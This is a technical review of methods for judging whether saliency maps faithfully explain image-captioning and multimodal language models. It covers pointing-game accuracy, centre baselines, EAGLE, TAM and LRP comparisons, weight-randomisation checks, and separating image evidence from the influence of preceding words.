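The positive scores add up to 2.0, and 1.5 of that lies in the box, so the correctness is 0.75. The highest score, 0.6, is also in the box, so the map counts as a hit. But the box is rectangular, so it can include background around the hydrant. If the cell with 0.6 contains only grass beside the hydrant, the map counts as a miss under the mask version, and the share of relevance on the hydrant itself is 0.45.

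The two scores can disagree. A map with 0.2 in one cell of the box, 0.1 in the other three and 0.125 in each of the twelve cells outside would also score a hit. Its correctness would be only 0.25, which is what a uniform map would get because the box covers a quarter of the picture.

Correctness also depends on where a method sets its zero point. Adding 0.5 to every cell in the table preserves their ranking but lowers the correctness from 0.75 to 0.36. This matters for masking methods such as RISE, which give irrelevant pixels scores above zero. The pointing game avoids this problem, but only by ignoring everything in the map except its highest point.

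Both scores need a baseline, because large objects are easy to hit by chance. If a field fills 90% of a photograph, a point chosen at random lands on it 90% of the time.

### Words that have a location

For the caption "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", COCO's boxes can be used to test only "fire hydrant", because grass and fields are not among its 80 categories. Flickr30k Entities covers more because its boxes are linked to noun phrases, including those for clothing, body parts and scenes. Neither dataset can be used to test "sitting", and it is unclear whether a good map for that word should mark the base of the hydrant, the grass under it, or both. "In" names a relation between two things, and "a" may need no image evidence. Even "red" is hard to test, because a map inside the hydrant's box could reflect the hydrant's colour or its shape.

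Location tests also exclude wrong words, since a hallucinated object has no bounding box. This is a serious limitation, because people often want an explanation when the caption is wrong. Sun and colleagues' location test covers 4,691 correctly predicted object words from their Ada-LSTM model, just under half of the 9,645 in their masking test on the same model.

### Pointing at the middle of the picture

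Ramanishka and colleagues, who make their maps by showing the captioning model one region at a time, ran both kinds of test on Flickr30k Entities. They fed the model human-written captions, so that every noun phrase came with boxes, and added up the scores of the words in each phrase. The results therefore show how well the model connects given phrases with regions, which isn't quite the same as explaining captions it generates itself.

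They compared their maps with two baselines that make no use of the model: a random point and the centre of the picture.

| Type of phrase | Random point | Centre | Highest point of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 10.0% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Clothing | 15.1% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Instruments | 17.9% | 49.6% | 45.8% |
| Animals | 24.0% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| Vehicles | 27.5% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| People | 31.8% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
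| Scenes | 52.4% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| Other | 24.6% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| All phrases | 26.8% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

The maps compare well with a random point, but they beat the centre point by less than one percentage point overall and do worse than it on four of the eight object types, including people. Ramanishka and colleagues point out that photographers tend to put people in the middle, so always choosing the centre could work about as well without using the model. The maps are clearly better than the centre only for animals and the "other" group, and Ramanishka and colleagues suggest that these objects are more often off-centre.

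The maps scored 0.473 on the share of relevance inside the boxes, compared with 0.325 for a uniform map and 0.387 for the attention weights of an earlier captioner. A version of that captioner whose attention had been trained to fall on the right objects scored 0.433. The pictures were cropped to their central part, which favours maps that concentrate relevance near the centre. Without a centre-weighted map for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the 0.473 comes from the model.

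### Taking the best of eight attention heads

Sun and colleagues used correctness to compare attention with several explanation methods on COCO. On Ada-LSTM, which has a single set of attention weights, the three methods that produce pixel-level maps (LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation) located objects at least as well as attention did. This did not hold for their other model, MH-FC, which has eight attention heads.

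Sun and colleagues scored the two models differently, though. For MH-FC, they made a separate map through each of the eight heads, scored each map against the box, and kept the highest score. MH-FC scored higher than Ada-LSTM with every method, and the gap was largest with attention and LRP. They concluded that at least one head locates the object accurately.

Keeping the maximum raises the score even when no head has any skill. Imagine that each head puts all its weight on one of ten equal regions, chosen at random, and that the object fills one of them. A single head scores 0.10 on average. The chance that at least one of eight independent heads lands on the object is

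$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

so the best-of-eight score averages 0.57. Real heads aren't random or independent, and the true effect could be much smaller. But the comparison between the two models includes some of this bonus, and nobody can subtract it without a baseline of eight random maps.

This evaluation also has a practical problem, because it uses the bounding box to choose which head to score, and the choice can differ for each word. Someone explaining a new caption has eight maps but no box for choosing among them. Choosing one head on a separate set of images, then testing only that head, would measure how accurate a map that person could expect.

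The same experiment gave a more useful result when Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement with only the negative part of each map, which is supposed to mark evidence against the word. Little of this negative relevance fell inside the object's box with LRP, but much of it did with Guided Grad-CAM. The sign of an LRP score therefore appears to be informative, whereas Guided Grad-CAM gives the object both positive and negative scores, so their signs can't be read as evidence for and against the word.

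### The pointing game on recent models

Chen and colleagues, who developed the search method EAGLE, used the pointing game to test explanations of object words in captions generated by four multimodal language models. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with boxes, then with masks.

| Model | LLaVA-CAM | TAM | IGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 24.7% / 11.7% | 18.2% / 14.3% | 66.2% / 55.8% | 80.5% / 77.9% |
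| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 10.5% / 6.2% | 52.9% / 43.8% | 58.2% / 49.7% | 81.0% / 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.8% / 14.3% | 53.7% / 40.6% | 67.3% / 59.6% | 77.9% / 73.8% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 32.0% / 22.1% | 57.8% / 46.5% | 57.8% / 51.8% | 80.5% / 77.6% |

EAGLE does best in every comparison. Its score also drops the least when masks replace boxes, by about 3 to 4 points, probably because its patches follow edges in the image and so rarely include both the object and its background.

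Chen and colleagues report an average lead over TAM of 36.42% with boxes and 42.63% with masks. These figures match the average gap in percentage points across three of the four models, excluding the smaller Qwen2.5-VL. Much of the average comes from LLaVA-1.5, on which TAM nearly fails. The lead with boxes is still large on the other three models, at 23 to 28 points.

The test for LLaVA-1.5 probably used just 77 words, because every figure for that model is a multiple of 1/77. With that sample size, EAGLE's lead over IGOS++ is 62 hits to 51, and a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The figures for the other models are consistent with samples of about 300 words.

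Chen and colleagues report no centre baseline. Ramanishka and colleagues' centre baseline of 49% is for Flickr30k phrases, which differ from COCO words, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it still makes TAM's 53% on Qwen2.5-VL hard to interpret. EAGLE's 80% is much less likely to come from pointing at the middle of the image.

Even so, this result tests only a small part of what EAGLE does. An EAGLE map gives its highest score to the first patch that the search selects, so pointing accuracy depends on that patch alone. With 64 patches, the search finds it in the first 64 of its 2,080 trials. A program that stopped there would get the same accuracy with about 3% of the trials. Pointing accuracy also does not measure whether the other 63 patches are in a sensible order.

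The location scores and the masking tests also rank different methods second. On both Qwen2.5-VL models, IGOS++ points to the object more often than TAM does, yet TAM had better insertion and deletion scores for single words. Chen and colleagues attribute the location scores of IGOS++ to its overly redundant maps, but a broad map should gain little when only its highest point is scored. Whatever the cause, a researcher who wants to know what the model used would have to rely on the masking tests, despite their faults, because only they change the model's input.

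### Asking people about a map

People can judge maps that have no bounding box to compare them with, such as a map for a verb or a whole caption. Cafagna and colleagues explain a caption by hiding regions of the image and measuring how much the caption's meaning changes. They designed a human evaluation to test whether regions taken from the model's image encoder give people more detailed and complete explanations than plain squares do.

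The researchers used OFA, a pretrained model that writes captions and answers questions, and COCO photographs that also have captions about the scene, the action and the reason for it. They expected a question about where people are to produce a broad positive area, and a question about what the people are doing to produce a small one. For the answer "drinking", the explanation built from 11 encoder regions closely followed the outline of the glass, while the one built from 12 squares spread the glass over several squares.

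More squares could show more detail, but each added square doubles the number of combinations to test. When Cafagna and colleagues divided the picture into as many as 256 squares and still tested only 2,048 combinations, the explanations became unreliable. Comparing 11 regions with 12 squares is therefore fair in terms of computing time.

It is less fair as a guide to faithfulness, because part of the extra detail doesn't come from masking. Masking gives each region a single score, which Cafagna and colleagues then multiply by the encoder's heatmap for that region, so some pixels look more important than others. A rater who praises the detail is therefore partly praising shading that shows how strongly the encoder responded at each point, not how much each point affected the caption.

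An example from Cafagna and colleagues shows why looking at an explanation map isn't enough to judge it. The encoder regions overlap by 0.77% of the picture on average. When they removed the overlap by assigning each shared pixel to one region, the map for "drinking" changed visibly. They describe the example as cherry-picked and consider the changed map misleading. Perhaps it is, but a viewer who prefers the map centred on the glass is relying on an idea of what drinking looks like. Covering the areas where the two maps disagree, to see which ones change the model's answer, would settle the question.

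Human ratings could be more useful if raters predicted the model's behavior, because their answers could then be checked by running the model. For example, a researcher could show people an explanation map, ask which of two regions, when covered, will remove "hydrant" from the caption, and then run the model with each region covered. If the map helps people predict correctly, it contains information about the model, even if it looks odd.

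### Evidence outside the box

Location tests and human ratings can both penalise a faithful explanation if the model did not use the object. If a captioner writes "cow" because it detects a pasture, a faithful map marks the grass and gets a correctness score near zero. Ramanishka and colleagues found a similar case in a video that their model captioned "a woman is skating on the snow". The map for "skating" marked the snow and largely ignored the skier, which they suggest could explain the mistake. A tester who had drawn a box around the skier would have counted this map as a failure, although it was one of their most informative.

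Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *See or Guess*, give an idea of how often captioning models can produce a phrase from the surroundings alone. They took a phrase from a human caption, blacked out every box belonging to it in the image, and had three models describe what was left. The table shows how often the new caption still contained the hidden phrase.

| Model | Flickr30k Entities | COCO |
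|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 20% | 64% |
| BLIP | 12% | 34% |
| BLIP2 | 8% | 30% |

Cao and colleagues attribute these cases to learned associations, such as the frequent appearance of a man in pictures of rivers. Some cases may have a simpler cause, such as another man still in view. The size and position of the black rectangle could also have indicated what was hidden. A model that can guess an object from its surroundings doesn't necessarily do so when the object is visible. Still, the figures for COCO are too high to assume that the evidence for an object word always lies in the object's box.

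The opposite failure, a map that scores well without explaining the captioning model, is just as easy to produce. An object detector, a program that draws boxes around things, could supply a map for "hydrant" by finding the hydrant and colouring it in. This map would do well on both location scores for every captioning model, even one that produced the word only because it often follows "a red fire", so it would be useless for telling the models apart.

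Comparing explanations with object locations is still useful. For a correct word such as "hydrant", the hydrant is the most likely evidence, so a method whose maps nearly always highlight other regions, like LLaVA-CAM's on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, is probably faulty. The check also takes little compute and catches simple bugs, such as shifted or upside-down maps.

Comparing an explanation with an object's location is a stronger test if the tester first establishes that the model needs the object. To do this, the tester covers the object's box, then covers areas of the same size elsewhere. If only the first mask makes the word much less probable, the model relies on the object, and a map that doesn't highlight it has left out real evidence. If covering the box makes no difference, a high location score is a reason to doubt the explanation. But when the cow and the pasture are each enough to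 produce "cow", covering either one alone changes little, so the tester should also try covering both.

### The correct region against four random ones

Cao and colleagues use a related procedure to compare captioning models. For a phrase such as "little girl", they take the region that contains the girl and four random regions of the same size. An explanation method called CXPlain then ranks the five regions by how much removing each one changes the model's loss, which measures its error on the phrase. The model passes if the girl's region ranks first, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

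Cao and colleagues used one explanation method to compare which model relies most on the expected region, whereas most location tests compare explanation methods on a single model. They had further trained ClipCap, BLIP and BLIP2 so that blacking out a phrase's region would make the phrase less probable. One version of the training used different preceding words for the full and masked images, and the other used the same words for both. Models trained either way passed the test more often than the original models. Those trained with the same preceding words did best on Flickr30k Entities, and the two versions were about equal on COCO.

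The improvement is unsurprising, since the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, but it does show that the effect of the training carried over to new images. Random regions are also a rather easy comparison, because many will land on sky or floor. A harder test would include the most likely contextual evidence, such as the girl's bicycle.

BLEU-4, which measures how much a model's captions overlap with human ones, barely changed, even though the models had come to depend more on the image regions that people would expect. On ordinary Flickr30k photographs, BLIP scored 37.14 on the 0-to-100 scale before the better version of the training and 37.00 after it. On COCO, it scored 34.63 before and 34.66 after.

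Cao and colleagues also report human ratings of "faithfulness", but for the captions rather than the explanations. Three raters judged how accurately each caption described its picture, on a scale from 0 to 2, and agreed with each other moderately well. On the masked Flickr30k pictures, BLIP's average rose from 0.74 to 0.87. "Faithfulness" here has a third meaning, besides map agreement and the accuracy of an explanation.

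### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and others, 2018) tests whether a map depends on what the model has learned, which none of these location tests checks. The tester computes a map, then replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and computes the map again after each step. A model with random weights can't recognise a hydrant, so if the map still looks much the same, it can't explain how the trained model recognised one.

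With a captioning model, the tester has to keep the original caption and explain the same word throughout, because a randomised model would write nonsense. Randomising only the decoder, which writes the words, would also be informative. The encoder would still respond to prominent objects, so a map that still marked the hydrant would reflect what stands out in the picture rather than why the model chose "hydrant".

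The weight-randomisation check is mainly useful for finding methods that fail, because passing it is only weak evidence in a method's favour. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass, since its maps from before and after randomisation would never match. Methods that only measure output probabilities, such as RISE and EAGLE, should usually pass too, because randomising the weights changes those probabilities.

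Sun and colleagues cite the check but don't report running it on their two captioning models, and Chen and colleagues' experiments don't include it either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that LRP, like Guided Backpropagation, fails some checks of this kind, but note that both methods gave more coherent maps of brain scans than other gradient-based methods. They add that their own location results are consistent with this. An edge detector's maps would also look coherent and often fall on objects, so a good location score doesn't show that a map depends on the model's weights.

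A simpler control needs no change to the model. For a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, the tester makes one map for each word and counts a success only if each map points to the object its word names. An edge detector fails because it returns the same map for both words. A program that always points at the centre also fails, unless the objects' boxes overlap there. An object detector would still pass, so this control can supplement a masking test but not replace it.

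## Separating image evidence from the influence of preceding words

An attribution map shows where in the picture the evidence for a word lies, but not how much of the word's probability came from the picture. TAM, for example, needs only a token's output vector to make a map, so it can make one for any token in the vocabulary, including "the". It can also make one for "hydrant" after "a red fire", even though the preceding words may have made "hydrant" nearly certain.

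Liang and colleagues measured how much of the picture such maps mark for function words. They counted a pixel as marked if it scored above the average cut-off between object and background in the maps for nouns in the same image. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, marked an average of 48% of the picture for function words on Qwen2-VL 2B. A similar map for "hydrant" might well convince people, even though nobody would believe that "the" depends on half of a photograph.

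### How much the image adds

The simplest check is to compute the word's probability twice with the same prefix, once with the photograph and once with a blank image. If "hydrant" has a probability of 0.95 with the photograph and 0.93 without it, the photograph added almost nothing after "a red fire", so there is almost no image influence for a map of that word to explain. The check takes two passes through the model, and a researcher could print both probabilities beside every map.

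As described earlier, Chen and colleagues, the developers of EAGLE, object that this check misses words whose probability rises and then falls as regions return. Their alternative, the influence score, uses the whole curve. EAGLE first ranks the image's $N$ patches. The program then restores the patches in that order, keeps the prefix fixed, and records the word's probability $p_r$ after $r$ patches. Finally, it subtracts the lowest of these probabilities from each of them and adds up the results:

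$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{N}\Big(p_r - \min_{1\le j\le N} p_j\Big)$$

A high score means the image strongly affects the word, and a low score means the word depends more on the language prior. The table applies the formula to five invented words and an image with four patches.

| Word | Blank | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | Full image | Full minus blank | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image has no effect | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
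| Rises, then falls | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Evidence returns early | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Evidence returns late | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| First patch is enough | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

For the second word, the sum is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.60. The simple check would class this word as independent of the image, but the influence score would not.

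The last row shows a flaw in the formula. This word depends completely on one patch, but it gets the same score as a word that doesn't depend on the image at all, because the sum starts at the first patch and never includes the blank image. A small hydrant could easily fit inside one patch. Including the blank image when finding the minimum would fix this and raise the word's score to 3.20.

The third and fourth words depend on the image equally, but their scores differ by a factor of three because their evidence returns at different points. This can happen when EAGLE ranks the patches for a whole caption and places the evidence for one word near the bottom. The algorithm in Chen and colleagues' supplement subtracts each probability from the highest instead of subtracting the lowest from each. That version gives the third word 0.60 and the fourth 1.80, which reverses their order. Anyone who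 reports influence scores should therefore state which version they used.

The difference between the curve's highest and lowest points, including the point for the blank image, would be easier to interpret. For the five words, this range is 0, 0.30, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. As with the influence score, a bump in the middle of the curve can affect the range but may only reflect how the model reacts to a half-covered picture. Chen and colleagues' experiments test EAGLE's maps but not the influence score, so it is unclear how often the score correctly identifies words that depend on the image.

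Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reliance on the image varies a lot between tasks. On LLaVA-1.5, the gap between EAGLE's insertion and deletion scores was 0.14 for whole COCO captions but only 0.05 for answers to MMVP, a set of visual questions. EAGLE's lead over the other methods was also generally smaller on MMVP, which they attribute to answers that rely heavily on reasoning and language priors.

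### Removing words from the prefix

A tester can also leave the image unchanged and remove preceding words. Sun and colleagues did this with their two captioning models on COCO test images. An explanation method scored every word before the target word. They deleted the three highest-scoring words, gave the model the shortened prefix, and measured the new probability of the target word. As a baseline, they deleted words at random.

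The test covered only words after the sixth position, so that each had a reasonably long prefix. This left 3,710 object words and 11,686 stop-words (common words such as "a" and "in") for Ada-LSTM, and 3,359 object words and 11,512 stop-words for MH-FC.

Deleting the words that LRP ranked highest lowered the target's probability most often and by the largest average amount. The gradient-based methods also beat random deletion on both measures. Sun and colleagues' text gives this order but not the size of the drops. The random baseline is also stronger than it may seem, because when the target is the seventh word, three words chosen at random from the six before it include on average half of the three that LRP removes.

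The drops are hard to interpret because deleting words can break the sentence's grammar. In Sun and colleagues' example, the target is "field" and the deleted words are "sitting", "in" and "a". This leaves the model to continue "a red fire hydrant in the grass", and "field" makes no sense after that, however clearly the photograph shows one. Deleting "grass", "in" and "a" instead would leave "a red fire hydrant sitting in the", which "field" can complete. A large drop may therefore mean that the deleted words were necessary for the grammar rather than that they suggested a field. Replacing words with others of the same kind, such as "sitting" with "standing", would keep the grammar intact.

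The position rule also excludes the clearest cases of a preceding word influencing the next. "Hydrant" is the fourth word of its caption, so the test never measures the influence of "fire" on it.

### Testing the image and the prefix together

Removing only the image or only some words can badly understate what each contributes. Suppose a tester measures the probability of "hydrant" in four conditions:

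| | After "a red fire" | After "a red" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Blank image | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Removing the photograph lowers the probability of "hydrant" by 0.10, removing "fire" lowers it by 0.25, and removing both lowers it by 0.93. The photograph and the word "fire" can each make "hydrant" likely without the other, so a tester who tried only the blank image would wrongly conclude that "hydrant" came almost entirely from the language prior.

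SHAP would divide the 0.93 by averaging over the two orders of removal. The photograph contributes 0.10 when "fire" is present and 0.68 when it is absent, so its share is 0.39. The share for "fire" is 0.54. Even this division is incomplete, because the model may have written "fire" because of the photograph. Some of the credit for "fire" would then belong to the photograph, which influenced "hydrant" through the earlier word.

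### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Recent methods for multimodal language models try to remove the effect of the prefix from the map itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show a COCO caption for which CAM's map for "fork" also marked areas that belonged to "plate", an earlier word. They found that tokens with closely related text tend to have similar maps. TAM, the method they propose, therefore subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier tokens, including those in the prompt:

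$$\bar A_t = \max\Big(0,\ A_t - s\sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}\,A_k\Big)$$

$A_t$ is the original map for the target, and $A_k$ is the map for an earlier token. The weight $r_k$ measures how strongly the model's state at that token points towards the target's output vector. This weight is zero if the two tokens are identical, so that a second "dog" does not cancel the evidence it shares with the first. The program sets the scale $s$ to bring the averaged map as close as possible to $A_t$, and a filter removes isolated specks.

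Li and colleagues give most weight to the earlier words most closely related to the target, because they expect these to interfere most. The subtraction method from Liang and colleagues, described earlier, instead gives related positions the least weight.

Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2-VL 2B captions for COCO images. For object words, the score is the area of overlap between the marked region and the object's outline, divided by the total area they cover together. For function words, the score is the share of the image left unmarked. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

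| Weights for the earlier maps | Object words | Function words | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| All equal | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| More for related words, as in TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Less for related words | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |

Subtraction helps slightly with object words, and equal weights help most. The elaborate weights improve the combined score only because they empty the maps for function words. An empty map for "the" is probably correct, but it is little evidence of whether the map for "fork" is correct.

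In a sample of 479 object words, Liang and colleagues found that the subtraction cut the scores outside the object's outline by 83%, but it also cut those inside by 58%.

Li and colleagues say that their scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They consider masking tests invalid for these models because changing the image changes the generated text. Liang and colleagues avoided that problem by using fixed-prefix scoring, but they compared their complete method with TAM and CAM. They did not run the masking test on it without the subtraction, so the subtraction's effect on faithfulness remains unknown.

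None of this measures how much the prefix contributed to the word. Subtracting the map for "fire" from the map for "hydrant" removes the image areas they share. Even if "a red fire" had made "hydrant" certain, the remaining map might still mark the hydrant neatly. TAM displays scores for the earlier words beside the map, but these measure similarity inside the model, not how far the probability of "hydrant" would fall without each word.

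### Explaining hallucinated objects

Hallucinated objects should be a good test of these methods, because a word for something that isn't in the picture may depend more on the preceding words. Sun and colleagues tested whether image maps for hallucinated words differ from maps for correct ones. They used Ada-LSTM on Flickr30k and the 20 most frequent object words, which gave 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated cases. They reduced each map to one number, such as its mean or its 5th percentile (the value below which 5% of the pixels fall).

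The table shows how well each number separates correct words from hallucinated ones. It reports AUC, the chance that a random correct word scores higher than a random hallucinated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Number taken from the map | LRP | Grad-CAM | Attention | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 0.439 | 0.462 |
| Median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
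| Mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.531 | 0.432 | 0.465 |
| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

LRP has the highest AUC, but 0.602 is too low to be much use for flagging errors. It is also almost the same as the 0.6005 that Sun and colleagues got from $1-\beta_t$, the weight Ada-LSTM gives to the image when it generates the word. The difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 0.014 with this many words. The attention weights did worse than LRP on the first three measures. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that attention alone can't reliably separate hallucinated outputs from correct ones.

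Even a perfectly faithful method might not do much better, because hallucinations have different causes. In five of Sun and colleagues' six examples, the LRP map for the hallucinated word contained mostly negative scores, which they interpret as a sign that the word came mainly from the preceding text. In the sixth, the caption described a man holding a banana, and the map gave positive scores to a yellow frisbee. That map is probably right, because the model misidentified the frisbee as a banana, and a faithful map should then look like the map for a real banana. Sorting the hallucinated words first, by whether they keep their probability on a blank image, would make the test more informative.

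In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) had models write free captions and converted the internal state at each layer into word probabilities. They tracked how early in the layers the model favoured the 40 or so tokens that ended up most likely. This happened earlier for real objects than for hallucinated ones. The difference might help to detect errors, but settling early doesn't show that a word came from the image. The paper cites earlier work in which function words, which hardly need an image, settled before content words.

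### Correcting wrong answers on RePOPE

Chen and colleagues applied the correction test described earlier to RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. They removed the regions that EAGLE ranked as most responsible for a wrong answer until the model answered correctly.

One measure was the average share of regions that had to be removed to correct an error. EAGLE improved on the best competing method by 73% to 83% on this measure. The other was the share of errors corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions, which was 106% to 109% higher with EAGLE across the three models. These are relative gains, so they don't show what share of the errors EAGLE corrected.

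Some individual cases are convincing. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, and the map marked a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly behind a fork but detected it once the testers covered the head of the fork. The fork probably caused the error, since it's hard to see why covering it would otherwise have helped.

The overall figures need more caution, because EAGLE again searches for the outcome that the test measures. A useful control would be to ask about objects that are absent and search for regions whose removal turns a correct "No" into a false "Yes". If this search succeeded as often as the search for corrections, many of the corrections could be artifacts of masking.

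RePOPE also differs from captioning because the question names the object and the model answers "Yes" or "No" as its first word, so it has written nothing that could have influenced the answer. In a free caption, a model might write "fork" because it has just written "a plate of food with broccoli and a". No region of the picture would be responsible, and covering regions might never correct the mistake. The RePOPE results therefore show that EAGLE can find visual causes of errors, but not that it can tell these errors apart from ones caused by words the model has already written.

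### Using relevance scores to train the model

Sun and colleagues also used LRP to train their models to rely on better evidence. The model first writes a caption. For each word that isn't a stop-word, LRP passes relevance back through the last layer only, to the two vectors that feed it. These are $c_t$, which holds the attended information, and $h_t$, the decoder's state. The program scales the relevance scores to lie between −1 and 1, calls them $\rho_c$ and $\rho_h$, and makes a new prediction:

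$$\hat p_t = f\big((1+\rho_c)\odot c_t + (1+\rho_h)\odot h_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the last layer, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. A relevance of 1 doubles a component, −0.5 halves it, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Training compares the new prediction with human captions. For models that had learned only from word probabilities, the loss gives equal weight to the original and the new prediction. For models that had also trained on CIDEr, the reward uses captions generated from the new prediction.

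The method needs no bounding boxes or other human annotation beyond the captions. However, it strengthens whatever supported the word, which can include the preceding words as well as the image, because $h_t$ carries information about those words.

Sun and colleagues applied it to eight models per dataset for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and gave the baseline models an ordinary epoch instead. They measured mean average precision, which rises when the objects named in the captions are more often correct, for 20 frequent object words in Flickr30k and 25 in COCO. The table shows the differences from the baseline in points. "Regions" means the encoder supplied features for 36 candidate objects, and "grid" means it supplied ordinary CNN features.

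| Model | Flickr30k precision | Flickr30k CIDEr | COCO precision | COCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-LSTM, grid, trained on CIDEr | +1.5 | −0.2 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Ada-LSTM, regions, trained on CIDEr | +0.8 | −1.9 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| MH-FC, grid, trained on CIDEr | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| MH-FC, regions, trained on CIDEr | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ada-LSTM, grid | +2.3 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −3.9 |
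| Ada-LSTM, regions | +4.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −4.4 |
| MH-FC, grid | +3.7 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| MH-FC, regions | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Precision rose for all eight Flickr30k models, by 2.1 points on average. On COCO, it rose for five and fell slightly for three. Sun and colleagues suggest that COCO models had less bias to correct because COCO has more training data and a more balanced vocabulary.

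Precision for frequent words is a narrow measure of hallucination. A model can raise its precision by naming fewer objects, and Sun and colleagues left out recall because they did not want to reward listing everything in the picture. They also did not try random weights in place of the relevance scores. Randomly strengthening and weakening features can itself make a model more robust, so the gains aren't firm evidence that LRP found the right features.

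### What caption scores reveal about grounding

The sentence-level scores barely reflected the improvement in precision. CIDEr changed by less than 2 points for 14 of the 16 models and fell by about 4 for the other two. All the other metrics changed by less than one point. The Ada-LSTM model with the largest gain in precision, 4.3 points, lost 1.1 points of CIDEr. A researcher who saw only the caption scores would have concluded that the training had no effect or was slightly harmful.

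Sun and colleagues found that captions whose CIDEr scores improved after the training tended to be for images whose human captions contained rarer words. The average score can therefore stay flat while some captions improve and others get worse, and their examples include both. One model changed "a table with a cake" to a description of people playing a video game, which corrected the objects but also rewrote most of the sentence.

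Their tables report METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors that a language model assigns them. They don't include BLEU-4, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about it. The training by Cao and colleagues, described earlier, is direct evidence because it made BLIP depend more on the expected image regions while BLEU-4 barely changed. To check whether such training changed what a model relies on, a researcher has to remove the image or the preceding words and measure the probabilities again.
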